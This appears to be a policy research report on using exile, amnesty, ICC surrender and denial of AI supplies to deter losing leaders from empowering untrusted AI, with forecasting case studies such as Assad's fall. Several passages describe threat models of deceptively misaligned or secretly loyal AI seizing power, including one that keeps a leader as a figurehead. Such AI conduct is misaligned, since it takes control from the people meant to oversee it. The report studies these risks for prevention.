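# Exile, amnesty and face-saving exits as ways to keep losing leaders from turning to untrusted AI

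## Why a losing leader might turn to an untrusted AI, and what a safe exit would change

In a safe exit, a ruler gives up power or backs away from a fight and receives protection in return. The protection can be exile in a country that agrees to shelter him, or an amnesty, which is a legal promise not to prosecute stated past acts. It can also be a more modest arrangement that diplomats call an off-ramp, which lets his government stop escalating on terms it can accept. Mediators have long used safe exits to end wars and dictatorships, despite objections that the people who need them most have often done terrible things. The International Criminal Court, a permanent court in The Hague, has existed since 2002 to try such people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression.

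Advanced AI adds a new reason to think about exits for losing leaders. A ruler who expects to lose his power, his freedom or his life may accept almost any gamble, and in future one such gamble could be to put his army, police or ministries under an AI system he does not trust. This report uses the term "desperate AI enlistment" for cases where a losing leader or faction gives wide power to an untrusted AI system because every other option looks worse. The harm could extend beyond the leader and even his country. A system with that much authority might act against its operators' wishes in ways they could not stop or correct, which researchers call loss of control.

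Outsiders have roughly three ways to make a losing leader less likely to turn to an untrusted AI. They can offer him a safe exit. They can keep chips, cloud access, expert help and model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system) out of his reach, an approach called denial. And they can watch for signs of desperation early enough that the first two still have time to work. Almost all the evidence comes from rulers who had no such AI, so the first step is to work out which parts of their behaviour should carry over.

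### Gambling for resurrection

The motive is much older than AI. Political scientists use the term "gambling for resurrection" for taking a risky course with a poor average outcome because only a long shot can save the person choosing it. The usual reference in the study of war, *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994), analyses the relation between a head of state and the public he answers to. The public knows far less than he does about a foreign war, so it cannot tell whether entering one was sensible at the time and has to decide whether to keep him based on how the war went. Removing leaders who do badly in war deters reckless ones, but it also removes some good leaders who made the best decision available and were unlucky. It also leads a losing leader to gamble for resurrection by continuing a war that a well-informed public would end, because ending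 it would cost him his office.

A losing leader may benefit from fighting on even when his country would do better to settle. Suppose, with invented figures, that the country would lose 20 by making peace today, while fighting on gives it a one-in-ten chance of losing nothing and a nine-in-ten chance of losing 40. It would lose 36 on average by fighting on, so it should settle. But the leader will lose office if he settles or is defeated, so he fights on for the one-in-ten chance of staying in power.

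The awkward part of Downs and Rocke's result is that the gamble comes out of the same penalty that restrains adventurous leaders in the first place, so nobody can simply abolish the penalty and be done with it. (Safe exits soften a penalty too, and they inherit this difficulty.)

Later work examined which leaders are most likely to gamble. Prorok (2013), in a dissertation on how civil wars end, argues that they are the leaders whom both their own side and their opponents hold responsible for the war. These leaders are more likely than others to be punished for performing poorly, so they have more reason to prolong a losing war in the hope that their prospects improve. *Peace at What Price?* (2015), a book on why some leaders stay in wars they are unlikely to win, similarly argues that a leader whom people can credibly link to the decision for war faces a much higher risk of punishment at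 home if he fails to win it than a leader without that link.

Not every losing leader is desperate. The Cato Institute's *Why Putin May Endure* argues that in recent decades even rulers who suffered spectacular military setbacks have often kept their jobs. Its examples include Saddam Hussein and Gamal Abdel Nasser, who lost the 1967 war with Israel humiliatingly and was still president of Egypt when he died of a heart attack three years later. A leader like Nasser could survive accepting defeat and had no need to gamble on a long shot. The concern here is the smaller group of leaders who expect defeat to ruin them personally.

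The motive should carry over to AI, since it doesn't depend on which long shot the leader takes. But using an untrusted AI differs from fighting on with his own army, because the army mostly does what he tells it and the AI may not.

A losing leader could have several reasons at once to doubt that an AI system will do what he wants. Its training may have left it with aims its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. It may also be secretly loyal to someone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes systems that covertly advance another party's interests while appearing to serve the user, and lists foreign adversaries among those who might plant such a loyalty. A collapsing regime might well be running a stolen or downloaded copy, with few engineers left to examine it. Well-staffed developers have trouble too. In July 2026 OpenAI announced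 that it was working with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to address a security incident that arose during a model evaluation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) counts the episode among recent loss-of-control incidents.

### The leader's choice

Put the two options side by side as the leader sees them. If he takes the exit, he gets a life in exile, discounted by the chance that somebody breaks the promise. If he stays, he gets power, discounted by the chance that he fails to hold on to it. Leaving is better for him when

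(value of safe exile) × (chance the promise is kept) > (chance of winning) × (value of staying in power)

"Winning" here means coming out of the crisis still in power, whatever happened at the front. By that measure Nasser won in 1967.

Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to the leader, safe exile 50, and defeat, surrender to a court or a broken promise of exile 0. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Without AI, the leader has a 5% chance of winning, so fighting on is worth 5 to him, and exile is better if he thinks the promise is more than 10% reliable. If an AI system raises his chance of winning to 30%, fighting on is worth 30, and the promise must be more than 60% reliable. If AI could raise his chance above 50%, he would reject exile even if he fully trusted the promise.

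The best argument that a jump of that kind is plausible is that AI would help a losing leader more than most. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers who follow orders, civil servants who turn up, and a workforce that keeps the economy going. A losing leader is very often one whose people have begun to leave, so AI systems that could do their work would help him much more than a ruler whose officers still obey. But Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons development and strategic planning, well beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025, and much of their argument depends on militaries and governments having already integrated such systems. A besieged regime with a stolen model and no robots may get much less than 25 extra points out of it.

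### Why the promise is the weak part

In the base case without AI, both sides would gain from a deal. The leader's enemies want him gone without another year of fighting, and he would rather have 50 than a one-in-twenty chance at 100. Such deals still fail, usually because of a commitment problem, in which one side will later be free, and tempted, to break the deal. Once the leader leaves, he has given up his bargaining power, and the new government faces voters or victims who want him on trial. He can see this coming, so he discounts any promise of safety. Prorok draws on theories of civil war with the same logic, in which each side hesitates to lay down arms because it cannot bind the other afterwards.

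A leader who chooses the AI instead faces the same problem with it. He has some leverage over the system while it still depends on his approval, data centres and electricity, but little once it commands the forces that keep him in office.

The 30% above ignored this, by taking for granted that an AI which wins for him also stays obedient. Suppose he doubts that, and suppose that if the system turns on him he ends up with nothing. With no exit on offer he will still enlist it as long as

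30% × (chance it stays obedient) > 5%

which holds for any chance above one in six. He would take on a system that he expected to turn against him four times out of five. Compare a secure ruler, who already has a 90% chance of keeping power and whom the same system could lift to 95%. He should refuse unless he thinks it nearly 95% likely to stay obedient. Both men may hold identical views about the AI. The desperate one accepts because the worst it can do to him is what he expects anyway, and whatever it might do to everybody else does not enter his sum.

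Even a mediocre exit can matter here. A promise he thinks is 40% reliable is worth 20 to him. That is less than the 30 he would get from a fully obedient AI, but more than the AI is worth to him if he gives it less than two chances in three of staying obedient. So the exit appeals most to leaders who understand how badly things could go with the AI, and least to those whose advisers have told them it is under control. Every term in the inequality depends on the leader's own beliefs, which may be badly wrong if he is surrounded by flatterers.

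### Exits and denial together

Denial acts on the other side of the inequality. Suppose outsiders try to keep the AI from him and he thinks they will succeed with some probability. His chance of winning is then an average of 5% and 30%, weighted by that probability, and the reliability he demands of the promise falls with it:

| Chance that denial works | His chance of winning if he stays | How reliable the promise must be |
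|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 100% | 5% | 10% |

So a mediator who cannot raise the promise's credibility above 40% needs denial to work more than 40% of the time. Improving either one means the other doesn't have to work as well, so even imperfect denial is useful.

Denial and a safe exit also depend on each other in a stronger sense. With no exit, the leader does better by gambling at any chance of success above zero. Denial then changes which gamble he takes, and he has every reason to keep looking for a way around it. Without denial, the exit has to be 60% reliable, and a leader who has habitually broken his own promises may doubt that others will keep theirs. With both in place, the exit has to be only 10% reliable, so the 40% promise that was too weak when he could use an obedient AI is four times as reliable as it needs to be.

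Setting the value of defeat at zero hides how a milder fate affects the leader's choice. Suppose defeat is worth 20 to him, because the court's prisons are decent and the trial is slow, and a broken promise of exile leads to the same fate. Exile is then better than defeat by 30, and power by 80. For exile to be the better choice, the promise must be about 13% reliable without AI and 80% reliable with it, which is higher than before in both cases. A mild fate makes both a broken promise and a failed gamble less frightening, but the effect on the gamble is larger because exile is only a little better than prison. On this arithmetic, a leader who faces something far worse than prison is easier to tempt into exile. That holds only if betrayal in exile and defeat at home lead to the same fate. It also leaves out the possibility that a failed gamble with an AI adds new crimes to the charges, which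 would favour leaving.

### What researchers have argued about AI

Davidson and colleagues discuss the untrusted case only briefly. They write that a group that had unknowingly failed to align its AI might attempt a coup with a deceptively misaligned system, meaning one that hides its real aims, and that the coup might succeed for a while, until the system took power for itself. They add that people would be less likely to use a system that was obviously misaligned. That is probably right for most plotters, but it applies less to the leader described above, who has a reason to go ahead even when the warning signs are plain. This is the main difference between desperate enlistment and the coups they study.

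Finnveden has since given a reason to think that any coup by AI makes it easy for a misaligned system to take over. The plotter has to trust the AI to seize power, and he cannot rely on people to keep it in check, since most of them oppose what he is doing. If the AI nevertheless hands him power, that is decent evidence that it was well aligned all along and would probably not have taken over anyway. The dangerous cases are therefore the ones where a coup helps the AI most. This seems to fit a losing leader even better than an ambitious one, because he has lost the support of the officers and officials who might have supervised the system. He may not find out that the AI has taken over, because a system that still needed a human leader for foreign governments to deal with could leave him in office, giving orders, for some time.

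*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that fear of losing control should deter states from racing to build artificial superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. If superintelligence would overwhelm any rival's military, as those who favour a race assume, then losing control of it would threaten the existence of the state that built it. Racing makes that loss of control more likely because it pressures everyone to build before they can control what they build. States that understand this and put their own survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and race only if they expect others to. The argument depends on the decision-maker caring about the survival of the state. A leader near defeat may not survive his fall, but his country very likely will, so the danger that should restrain a government gives him little reason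 to hold back.

Kempkey and colleagues come closest to addressing this question directly, in a paper on wars other than those between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars, regional wars and fights with armed groups. They cite a count of 61 state-based conflicts active in 2024, the most in a series that begins in 1946, so there are many wars that a leader might be losing. Most of their paper is about how such wars could draw in great powers or help terrorists. They call their hypothesis about loss of control "the most speculative" of the three, and they decline to quantify it because they think numbers would give false precision.

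Kempkey and colleagues see three ways in which smaller wars could raise the risk. First, war creates time pressure and scarcity, so a side may field a capable AI system before anyone has made it safe. Second, war weakens the state. A government whose clerks, analysts and commanders have died, fled or become overstretched may replace them with AI, giving it wide access to secret information and permission to act without human approval. They think this case is strongest in fragile states after long conflicts. Third, war makes problems with AI harder to detect and stop. Outside monitors may lack information from inside a conflict zone or be unable to tell whether an AI caused what they do see, and there may be nobody with the undisputed authority or physical access to switch it off.

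They acknowledge possible problems with each step. The first assumes that combatants fear defeat more than they fear a misaligned system, but Kempkey and colleagues allow that war could instead make commanders cling to slow, reliable tools because an error might be devastating. The inequality suggests that both reactions could occur in the same war. A side that is holding its own has a lot to lose from an unreliable system and should behave like the secure ruler, while a side about to collapse gains very little from caution. If that is right, asking whether war in general makes people more careful with AI will give a muddled answer, and it would be better to ask how close to ruin the person deciding is. The first step also assumes that making a system safe reduces its speed or capability. If the reduction turns out to be small, even a desperate leader would have no need to settle for the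 unsafe version.

Neither Kempkey and colleagues nor Davidson and colleagues report a case of a losing leader handing wide power to an AI system he distrusted. The July 2026 incident happened in a model evaluation and involved no war or desperate ruler. Kempkey and colleagues also make all three of their pathways conditional on the combatants getting highly capable systems, whether through arms racing or because developers publish model weights for anyone to download, and they do not try to forecast when that might happen.

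## Spotting leaders who are becoming desperate

Both an exit and a cut-off of AI supplies take time to arrange, so somebody has to notice early that a leader is heading for ruin. A leader is likely to hand wide power to an AI system he distrusts only if he expects to lose, expects severe punishment afterwards, and can get hold of a system that would improve his chances. The expected punishment matters as much as the expected defeat. The leader in the earlier example, for whom defeat was worth nothing, needed only a little more than one chance in six that the AI would obey. If defeat were worth 20 to him, and betrayal by the AI would still leave him with nothing, he would need better than even odds.

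No established tool forecasts all of this at once. Existing tools mostly forecast trouble in a country rather than desperation in its leader.

### What the forecasting tools predict

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict two years ahead which stable countries would fall into civil war, genocide, state collapse or a sharp retreat from democracy. They used only four inputs: regime type, infant mortality relative to the world average, whether four or more neighbouring states had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability in a partial democracy with factionalism, where rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, were over 30 times those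 in a full autocracy.

To test the model, they used it to rank the world's countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, with only data from before that year. Of the 21 outbreaks of instability in that decade, 18 came in countries ranked in the top fifth. But *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in those same ten years and was relatively poor in the more recent period, and that the Arab uprisings were not the only reason.

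Even at its best, the model would not be well suited to spotting desperate leaders. It leaves out countries already in conflict, where a leader is most likely to be losing a war. It also counts some events that leaders win as instability. One of the 21 outbreaks is Belarus in 1995, when President Alexander Lukashenko was tightening his hold on the country.

A second group of forecasts focuses on the leader. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, forecast cases where a leader loses power in breach of the state's own rules. Ward and Beger (2017) explain in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* that these cases include coups, rebellions and protests that bring a leader down. From 2014 the team sent the Task Force regular six-month forecasts of such changes. Their method combines seven models on different themes, each allowing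 for some countries being at no real risk. It draws partly on a large database of political events.

Irregular changes of leader are so rare that even a good forecast gives them a low probability. In a comment under Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a post on the forecasters' blog, a reader pointed out that their 9% for Thailand meant a 91% chance that nothing would happen. Beger replied that the data held 45 irregular changes against around 27,000 observations without one, so 9% was 50 times the base rate. That comparison is somewhat generous, because the observations appear to be single months and the 9% covered six of them. About nine times the base rate is fairer, and still useful. The team's forecasts did less well the following year. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) looks back at the first half of 2015,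 when Houthi rebels drove Yemen's president out of his capital. The team's highest forecast for any country had been 5.8%, for Burkina Faso, and Yemen was not in the top five.

The same group also made forecasts for coups alone. According to Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?*, its model for 2020 learned from data for 1960 to 2018 on rulers and elections, ethnic groups' access to power, democratic institutions, and development indicators such as infant mortality. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) gives two kinds of accuracy score. On the more lenient one, the models reach about 0.8, meaning a country about to have a coup outranks one that isn't about four times in five. The stricter score, which reflects how many of the alarms are real, was between 0.02 and 0.05 out of 1 on test data. According to Good Authority's *Where are coups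 most likely to occur in 2017?*, the model's 2016 forecast ranked Turkey 26th in the world for risk of any coup attempt. That was much higher than the year before, and an attempt did take place, but few governments would have been preparing for a coup in the country ranked 26th. The other well-known public project, CoupCast, made monthly estimates for every country. Its original files stop in August 2021, and its current team planned a relaunch for spring 2025.

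The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which predicts battle deaths month by month up to three years ahead (PRIO 2025). It uses data on past violence, socioeconomic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. PRIO used a version called fatalities003 for its 2026 forecasts. VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023.

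That record is less impressive than it sounds, because wars tend to continue and much of the skill comes from knowing where people died last year. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a method that uses only past patterns of violence, and the best VIEWS ensemble was alone in beating it, by a small margin. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which promotes a rival model, describes how VIEWS closely reproduced the previous year's map of deaths for the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 map squares, but only 7 squares saw that many. VIEWS does react to change, and its forecast for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month. But a death toll doesn't show which side is losing, let alone what its leader expects to happen to him.

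### Which losing leaders expect punishment

The information on punishment comes from Archigos, a dataset that Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza published in 2009. It records how each national leader gained and lost office, and whether exile, prison or death followed within a year. It covers past events and makes no predictions, so it has no accuracy score. Version 4.1 ends in 2015. Because of the one-year limit, Archigos lists a leader as safe even if his trial begins five years after he leaves office.

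Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compared whether leaders who lost wars in democracies, dictatorships and the mixed regimes in between kept office, only lost it, or were also exiled, jailed or killed. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to be exiled, jailed or killed after a modest defeat as well as after a disastrous one. Such a leader gains nothing by settling on moderately bad terms, so he "gambles for resurrection" by fighting on in the hope of winning. Goemans found that wars with a losing mixed regime last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides.

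In a later paper, *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), Goemans and Alexandre Debs argue that a leader will concede more for peace the less the outcome affects his hold on office and the milder the consequences of losing it. The same seems to be true in civil wars. In a random sample of civil wars from 1980 to 2010, Prorok found that when leaders bore responsibility for the war, the fighting was less likely to end or to bring concessions, and extreme outcomes were more likely.

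Goemans's mixed regimes and Goldstone's partial democracies are different categories, but they overlap, so some of the governments most likely to become unstable also have the leaders with most to fear from losing. That overlap should help anyone compiling a watch list. Dictators belong on the list too, because one who survives modest defeats may still face death or prison after a disastrous one. Goemans's finding concerns leaders who fought on with their own armies, so we can only guess whether such leaders would also gamble on an untrusted AI.

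### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose 4 of the world's roughly 200 governments have a desperate leader, and a model correctly flags 75% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It will flag 3 of the 4 governments with desperate leaders and about 39 of the other 196, so about 7% of its roughly 42 alarms will be real.

These figures are invented, but the real ones are no better. In Goldstone's test, 18 of the 251 cases in the top fifth for risk became unstable two years later, which is also about 7%. Some of the other 233 became unstable later, since Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth have an outbreak of instability within five years. But a mediator can't keep an offer of exile open in dozens of countries for five years on that basis.

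Even if the share of governments wrongly flagged were halved to 10%, only 3 of about 23 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the model could wrongly flag only 3 governments in 196.

A more practical approach is for analysts to check each government on the model's long list for fresh signs of desperation, such as lost territory, defections by officers and officials, a foreign patron withdrawing support, and sudden purchases of computing power. If this second screen kept nine in ten of the desperate governments and cleared nine in ten of the others, the 42 alarms would fall to about 7, of which nearly 3 would be real. That is probably too optimistic, because an unstable country that isn't desperate will often show some of the same signs. A shortage of money may be a better sign than most. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?*, which reports on statistical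 models of 150 countries, singles out a government's shrinking ability to pay its soldiers.

Purchases of computing power are the only one of these signs that relates to AI, and nobody has tested them as a warning. Governments buy computers for many ordinary reasons, and a regime with something to hide could rent capacity through a front company or run downloaded weights on machines it already owns. Checking whether a government could run a useful system at all may do more to shorten the list. A regime without engineers, data centres or reliable electricity is a less urgent concern, however desperate its leader is. This check will exclude fewer governments as capable systems become cheaper to run.

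### Who foresaw Assad's fall

The collapse of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria tests both steps. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group based in the north-west, attacked government territory, and by 8 December Assad had fled.

The statistical tools were of little use. Goldstone's model excludes countries already in conflict, so it would not have covered Syria. CoupCast was awaiting its relaunch, and a rebel victory isn't a coup in any case. Even a perfect forecast of battle deaths could have missed the government's fall, because its soldiers stopped fighting for it. ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2024) recounts that the rebels took most of their early gains without a fight because government forces withdrew. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, also has a forecasting tool, which it reported had under-predicted events in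 Syria that July.

Governments did no better at foreseeing Assad's fall. In *Why Assad's fall took the world by surprise* (Engelsberg Ideas), Alexander Bick, a former Syria director at the US National Security Council, writes that the collapse surprised the United States, Israel and Russia, and cites reports that the HTS leadership had not expected to get so far either. He blames assumptions more than missing information, since outsiders had come to accept Syria's division as permanent. Al Majalla's *How the world got Syria wrong* similarly argues that the regime had been decaying from within while diplomats treated the conflict as frozen.

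ACLED notes that observers had been warning of a rebel offensive for months. A bulletin apparently from the International Crisis Group, reposted by the blog mesazona (2024), listed Syria among ten conflict risk alerts for October. According to Syria Weekly's *SPECIAL* (2024), the rebels had prepared an offensive that month but called it off on Turkey's orders. But predicting a rebel attack is very different from predicting that the government will fall within a fortnight.

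Crowds of amateur forecasters saw Assad's fall coming only after the collapse had begun. On 2 December, after the rebels had taken Aleppo, rjfmgy (2024) asked on the site Good Judgment Open, *When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?* When the question closed, as Assad was fleeing, 64 forecasters put the chance that he would be gone before April at 80%. On 5 and 6 December, the 29 people who answered Metaculus' *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?* (2024) collectively gave him a 70% chance of still being in office at the end of the month.

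US officials had earlier made the opposite error and expected Assad to fall too soon. In August 2011 President Obama called on him to step aside. Bick writes that the call assumed the government's collapse was inevitable. That December a US envoy called Assad "the equivalent of a dead man walking." Anyone watching for desperation would have flagged Assad thirteen years too early, and might well have stopped watching by the time he fell.

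The second screen would have detected some warning signs in 2024. Russia was busy in Ukraine, Israel was attacking Iran's allies, including Hezbollah, and the Syrian army was short of soldiers and morale was low. These signs were visible for months, but they were also consistent with Assad staying in power, as he had before. Only the loss of territory was unmistakable. ACLED reports that the opposition doubled its share of the country from 11% to 22% in five days, which left about a week to respond.

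A collapse that fast also leaves the leader little time. Assad may not have thought he was losing until the last days of November, and by then he probably had too little time to install an unfamiliar AI system in a disintegrating army. A slower defeat gives a leader more time to find such a system, but it also gives outsiders more time to notice him. The worst case is a sudden collapse in a country that has already built capable AI into its forces, since the leader would only have to loosen the controls on it.

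### The harm that false alarms do

In the worked example, 39 governments that aren't desperate end up on the list. Outsiders may do harm if they respond by cutting off these governments' chips and cloud services, or by sending someone to discuss exile with the leader. The leader learns that foreign powers expect him to fall, and his officers may learn it too and start protecting their own interests.

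This could cause what the alarm was meant to prevent. The secure ruler in the earlier example would refuse any system he thought less than about 95% likely to obey. Suppose rumours of his fall lead so many of his officers to hedge their loyalties that his chance of keeping power without AI drops from 90% to 60%, while obedient AI could still give him a 95% chance. He would now accept a system he thought only 64% likely to obey. He might also conclude that machines are safer than officers who have begun talking to foreigners. Cutting him off from reputable suppliers could then push him towards a stolen or badly tested system.

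Rulers can also use coup warnings to their advantage. In May 2022 Mali's military government claimed to have foiled a Western-backed coup. IGCC's *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali* reports that observers were sceptical, and that some said the allegations helped the country's ruler, Assimi Goïta, consolidate his authority as discontent grew in the army. CoupCast's forecasts for that month did show a significant coup risk. A published forecast like that would make it easier for a ruler to justify a purge, whether or not anyone was plotting against him.

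The response should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is. If a leader is on the long list, that is enough reason for analysts to watch them more closely, which takes little effort and can be done without the leader knowing. Sanctions on computing and approaches about exile can wait until analysts find specific signs. Waiting carries risks, as Syria showed, so preparation that doesn't involve the leader, such as sounding out possible host countries in general terms, has to start before anyone is sure.

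## Judging whether an indictment has closed the way out

Once analysts are fairly sure that a leader is desperate, a mediator has to find out whether he still has anywhere to go. If his forces have killed civilians on a large scale, he may face a trial abroad as well as ruin at home, which makes any country's promise to shelter him worth less.

The ICC can issue arrest warrants but has no police, so it relies on states to arrest suspects and send them to The Hague. Member states have a legal duty to do this. How much a suspect has to fear therefore depends on where he lives, as Kim explains in *The Double Bind of International Justice* (2026). A ruler in office commands the officers who would have to arrest him at home. He can choose which countries to visit, and a foreign government that seized him would risk a serious conflict with his own. Mongolia, a member of the court, let Vladimir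 Putin visit and fly home in September 2024, eighteen months after the court issued a warrant for him.

A leader in exile has lost these protections. He has no army, the host's police know where he lives, and the host may hand him over when its government changes or a stronger state presses it to. Even a former leader who stays at home can lose his protection along with his office. In March 2025 police in the Philippines arrested Rodrigo Duterte, who was president until 2022, and put him on a plane to The Hague the same day. A warrant is therefore much more dangerous to a leader after he gives up power than while he holds it.

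### Exile before and after 1998

Idi Amin, under whose rule some 300,000 people were killed in Uganda, fled in 1979 as rebels and Tanzanian troops closed in on his capital. He retired to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Krcmaric argues in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) that Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast stayed in 2011, when their enemies were just as close, because exile had stopped being safe for culpable leaders, meaning those whose governments have committed mass killing. He dates the change to 1998, when states adopted the treaty that set up the ICC and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, in London. No state had previously arrested another country's former leader for international crimes.

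Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tested this by comparing how often culpable leaders and other leaders went into exile before and after 1998. In a test like this, each year a leader spends in office is one observation, and the researcher records whether he went into exile that year. Before 1998 the two groups fled at virtually the same rate. Since then culpable leaders have been about six times less likely to flee than the others.

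Krcmaric (2017), in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, reports that fewer ousted dictators now go into exile, but that leaders without atrocities on their record go as often as before. That second group makes this more than a before-and-after comparison, because exile should have become rarer for everyone if host countries had just become less generous or rulers more stubborn.

If culpable leaders can no longer leave, we would also expect them to fight longer. In his book, Krcmaric finds that since 1998 a civil war has been half as likely to end when a culpable leader is in power. If a war's chance of ending is the same every year, halving that chance doubles the war's expected length. In his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric (2015) found no link between a leader's culpability and the length of wars before 1998.

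The same reasoning implies a benefit, since a ruler who knows that atrocities will rule out a safe retirement has a reason not to commit them. Krcmaric finds that leaders since 1998 have been over six times less likely to begin mass killings than earlier leaders. He calls this trade-off the justice dilemma, because the threat that deters rulers from killing civilians also deters those who have already killed them from leaving.

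### How solid these findings are

The sixfold figure rests on very few exiles. *The Mechanism*, the book's chapter on exile, describes Charles Taylor of Liberia as one of the few culpable leaders who have gone into exile since 1998. Suppose, with invented figures, that culpable leaders have spent 300 years in office since then and that other leaders flee at a rate of 2% a year. At that rate, six culpable leaders should have fled. If only one did, culpable leaders are six times less likely to flee, and luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. If two did, they are only three times less likely. Bashar al-Assad, another culpable leader, fled to Russia in December 2024, after Krcmaric's book was published. The drop is probably real, but it could easily be half or twice as large as Krcmaric reports.

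The rates before 1998 are also somewhat uncertain. In Krcmaric's article, culpable and other leaders fled at nearly equal rates before then, while in the summary of *The Mechanism*, culpable leaders fled more often. The difference may be too small to be statistically significant. If it is real, the rate at which culpable leaders fled fell more steeply after 1998 than the article implies.

A single cut-off year makes for a crude test, because anything else that changed around then and affected murderous rulers more than others would look like an effect of international justice. The end of the Cold War could have done this, since it gave the superpowers less reason to look after their old clients. Pinochet's arrest was also a mixed warning to other rulers, because Britain let him go home on health grounds after about sixteen months. And since the ICC treaty and the arrest came within months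 of each other, the test can't separate fear of the court from fear of ordinary judges in foreign countries. The difference matters to a mediator because a host that hasn't joined the ICC has no general duty to carry out its warrants, but an exile who travels to a third country could still face an ambitious prosecutor there.

The finding about mass killing is the weakest of the three because every leader who has not yet killed civilians is supposed to feel the threat, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The finding on war length is stronger. Culpable leaders may well fight more bitter wars, but that should have made their wars longer before 1998 too.

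### When the danger at home is worse

While Krcmaric studied a change in the world's legal climate, Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, studied the court's involvement in particular wars. Her data cover each pair of a government and a rebel group that fought each other between 2002 and 2013, across 48 countries. She counted the court as involved if it had opened a preliminary examination or an investigation, or issued warrants. She found no evidence that its involvement helped wars to end. Where leaders faced little risk of punishment at home, it made wars less likely to end, and this effect faded as the risk at home rose.

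In *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (Just Security, December 2025), Prorok explains that a leader in serious danger at home gives little weight to the ICC. The court has no death penalty, its sentences are fairly short, and defendants get a proper trial, whereas a leader's enemies at home may torture or execute him. Merely negotiating can be fatal. Agents of the Iranian government killed the Kurdish leader Abdul Rahman Ghassemlou during peace talks in 1989.

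The earlier arithmetic gave a leader nothing for surrendering to a court, the same as for defeat, but Prorok argues that the two can be very different. In this example, which again uses invented figures, power is still worth 100 and death 0, but a trial in The Hague is worth 15. A cornered leader has a 5% chance of winning, and his enemies will kill him even if he makes peace. A second leader has a 30% chance of winning and could make peace and retire quietly at home, which is worth 40 to him. A warrant would give the second leader an even chance of ending up in The Hague if he retired.

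| Option | Cornered leader | Leader who could retire at home |
|---|---|---|
| Make peace, no warrant | 0 | 40 |
| Make peace, with a warrant | 0 | 27.5 |
| Fight on | 5 | 30 |
| Surrender to the court | 15 | 15 |

The warrant makes the leader who could have retired fight on. It gives the cornered leader a better option than any he had.

Some suspects have surrendered to the ICC. Bosco Ntaganda, a commander of the M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of Congo, walked into the US embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and asked to be sent to the court. Just Security cites analysts who think that infighting within M23 had put his life at risk. Ali Kushayb, a militia leader in Sudan's Darfur region, surrendered in 2020 after his protector, the dictator Omar al-Bashir, had fallen from power. The court convicted Ntaganda in 2019 and later sentenced him to 30 years in prison, but he is alive. Neither man had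 ever led a country, and a former president with more to lose might place far less value on surviving in prison.

A tolerable court could also make an untrusted AI less tempting. With no exit, the leader in the earlier example needed only a little more than one chance in six that the AI would obey. If he could go to The Hague instead, and valued that outcome at 15, he would need better than even odds. This exit doesn't require a mediator to negotiate it or a host country to agree to it, though someone has to get him safely to the court.

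Prorok's finding is hard to reconcile with Krcmaric's. Exile is most useful to a leader who is in danger at home, so blocking it should do the most harm in the cases where Prorok finds the court has little effect. The two findings may be compatible, because she measures how wars end and includes rebels, while he looks only at national leaders and at a threat they all face, whether or not the court has opened a case. But neither has tested the other's claim directly. There is fairly good evidence that a warrant keeps a leader fighting if he could safely retire at home, but the evidence that it leaves no way out for a leader who could survive only abroad comes mainly from Krcmaric's handful of exiles.

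Prorok's design has its own difficulty because the court steps in where the crimes are grave and local courts have failed, and such wars might have dragged on anyway. Prorok reports that her result survives statistical corrections for this, but these can only deal with differences that researchers have measured or modelled. A better reason to believe her is that the effect appears only where leaders are safe at home, and there would be no obvious reason for that pattern if the court were simply picking the longest wars. Still, by the end of 2013 the court had opened full investigations in only eight countries, so a few unusual wars could greatly affect her result.

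### The case that the court does little harm

The political scientist Michael Gilligan used a game-theoretic model in 2006 to argue that the ICC would not keep murderous rulers in power longer. In the table's figures, the cornered leader would surrender to the court, since surrender is worth 15 to him and holding out is worth 5. Foreign governments that know this can refuse him asylum, and he will go to The Hague instead of into exile. The leader with a 30% chance of winning would not surrender, so governments that want him gone will still have to offer him asylum. If asylum is worth 50 to him, he will take it. The court does not make either leader stay longer. It does leave some killers worse off than they would be without it, which should deter a few atrocities even though the court has no police.

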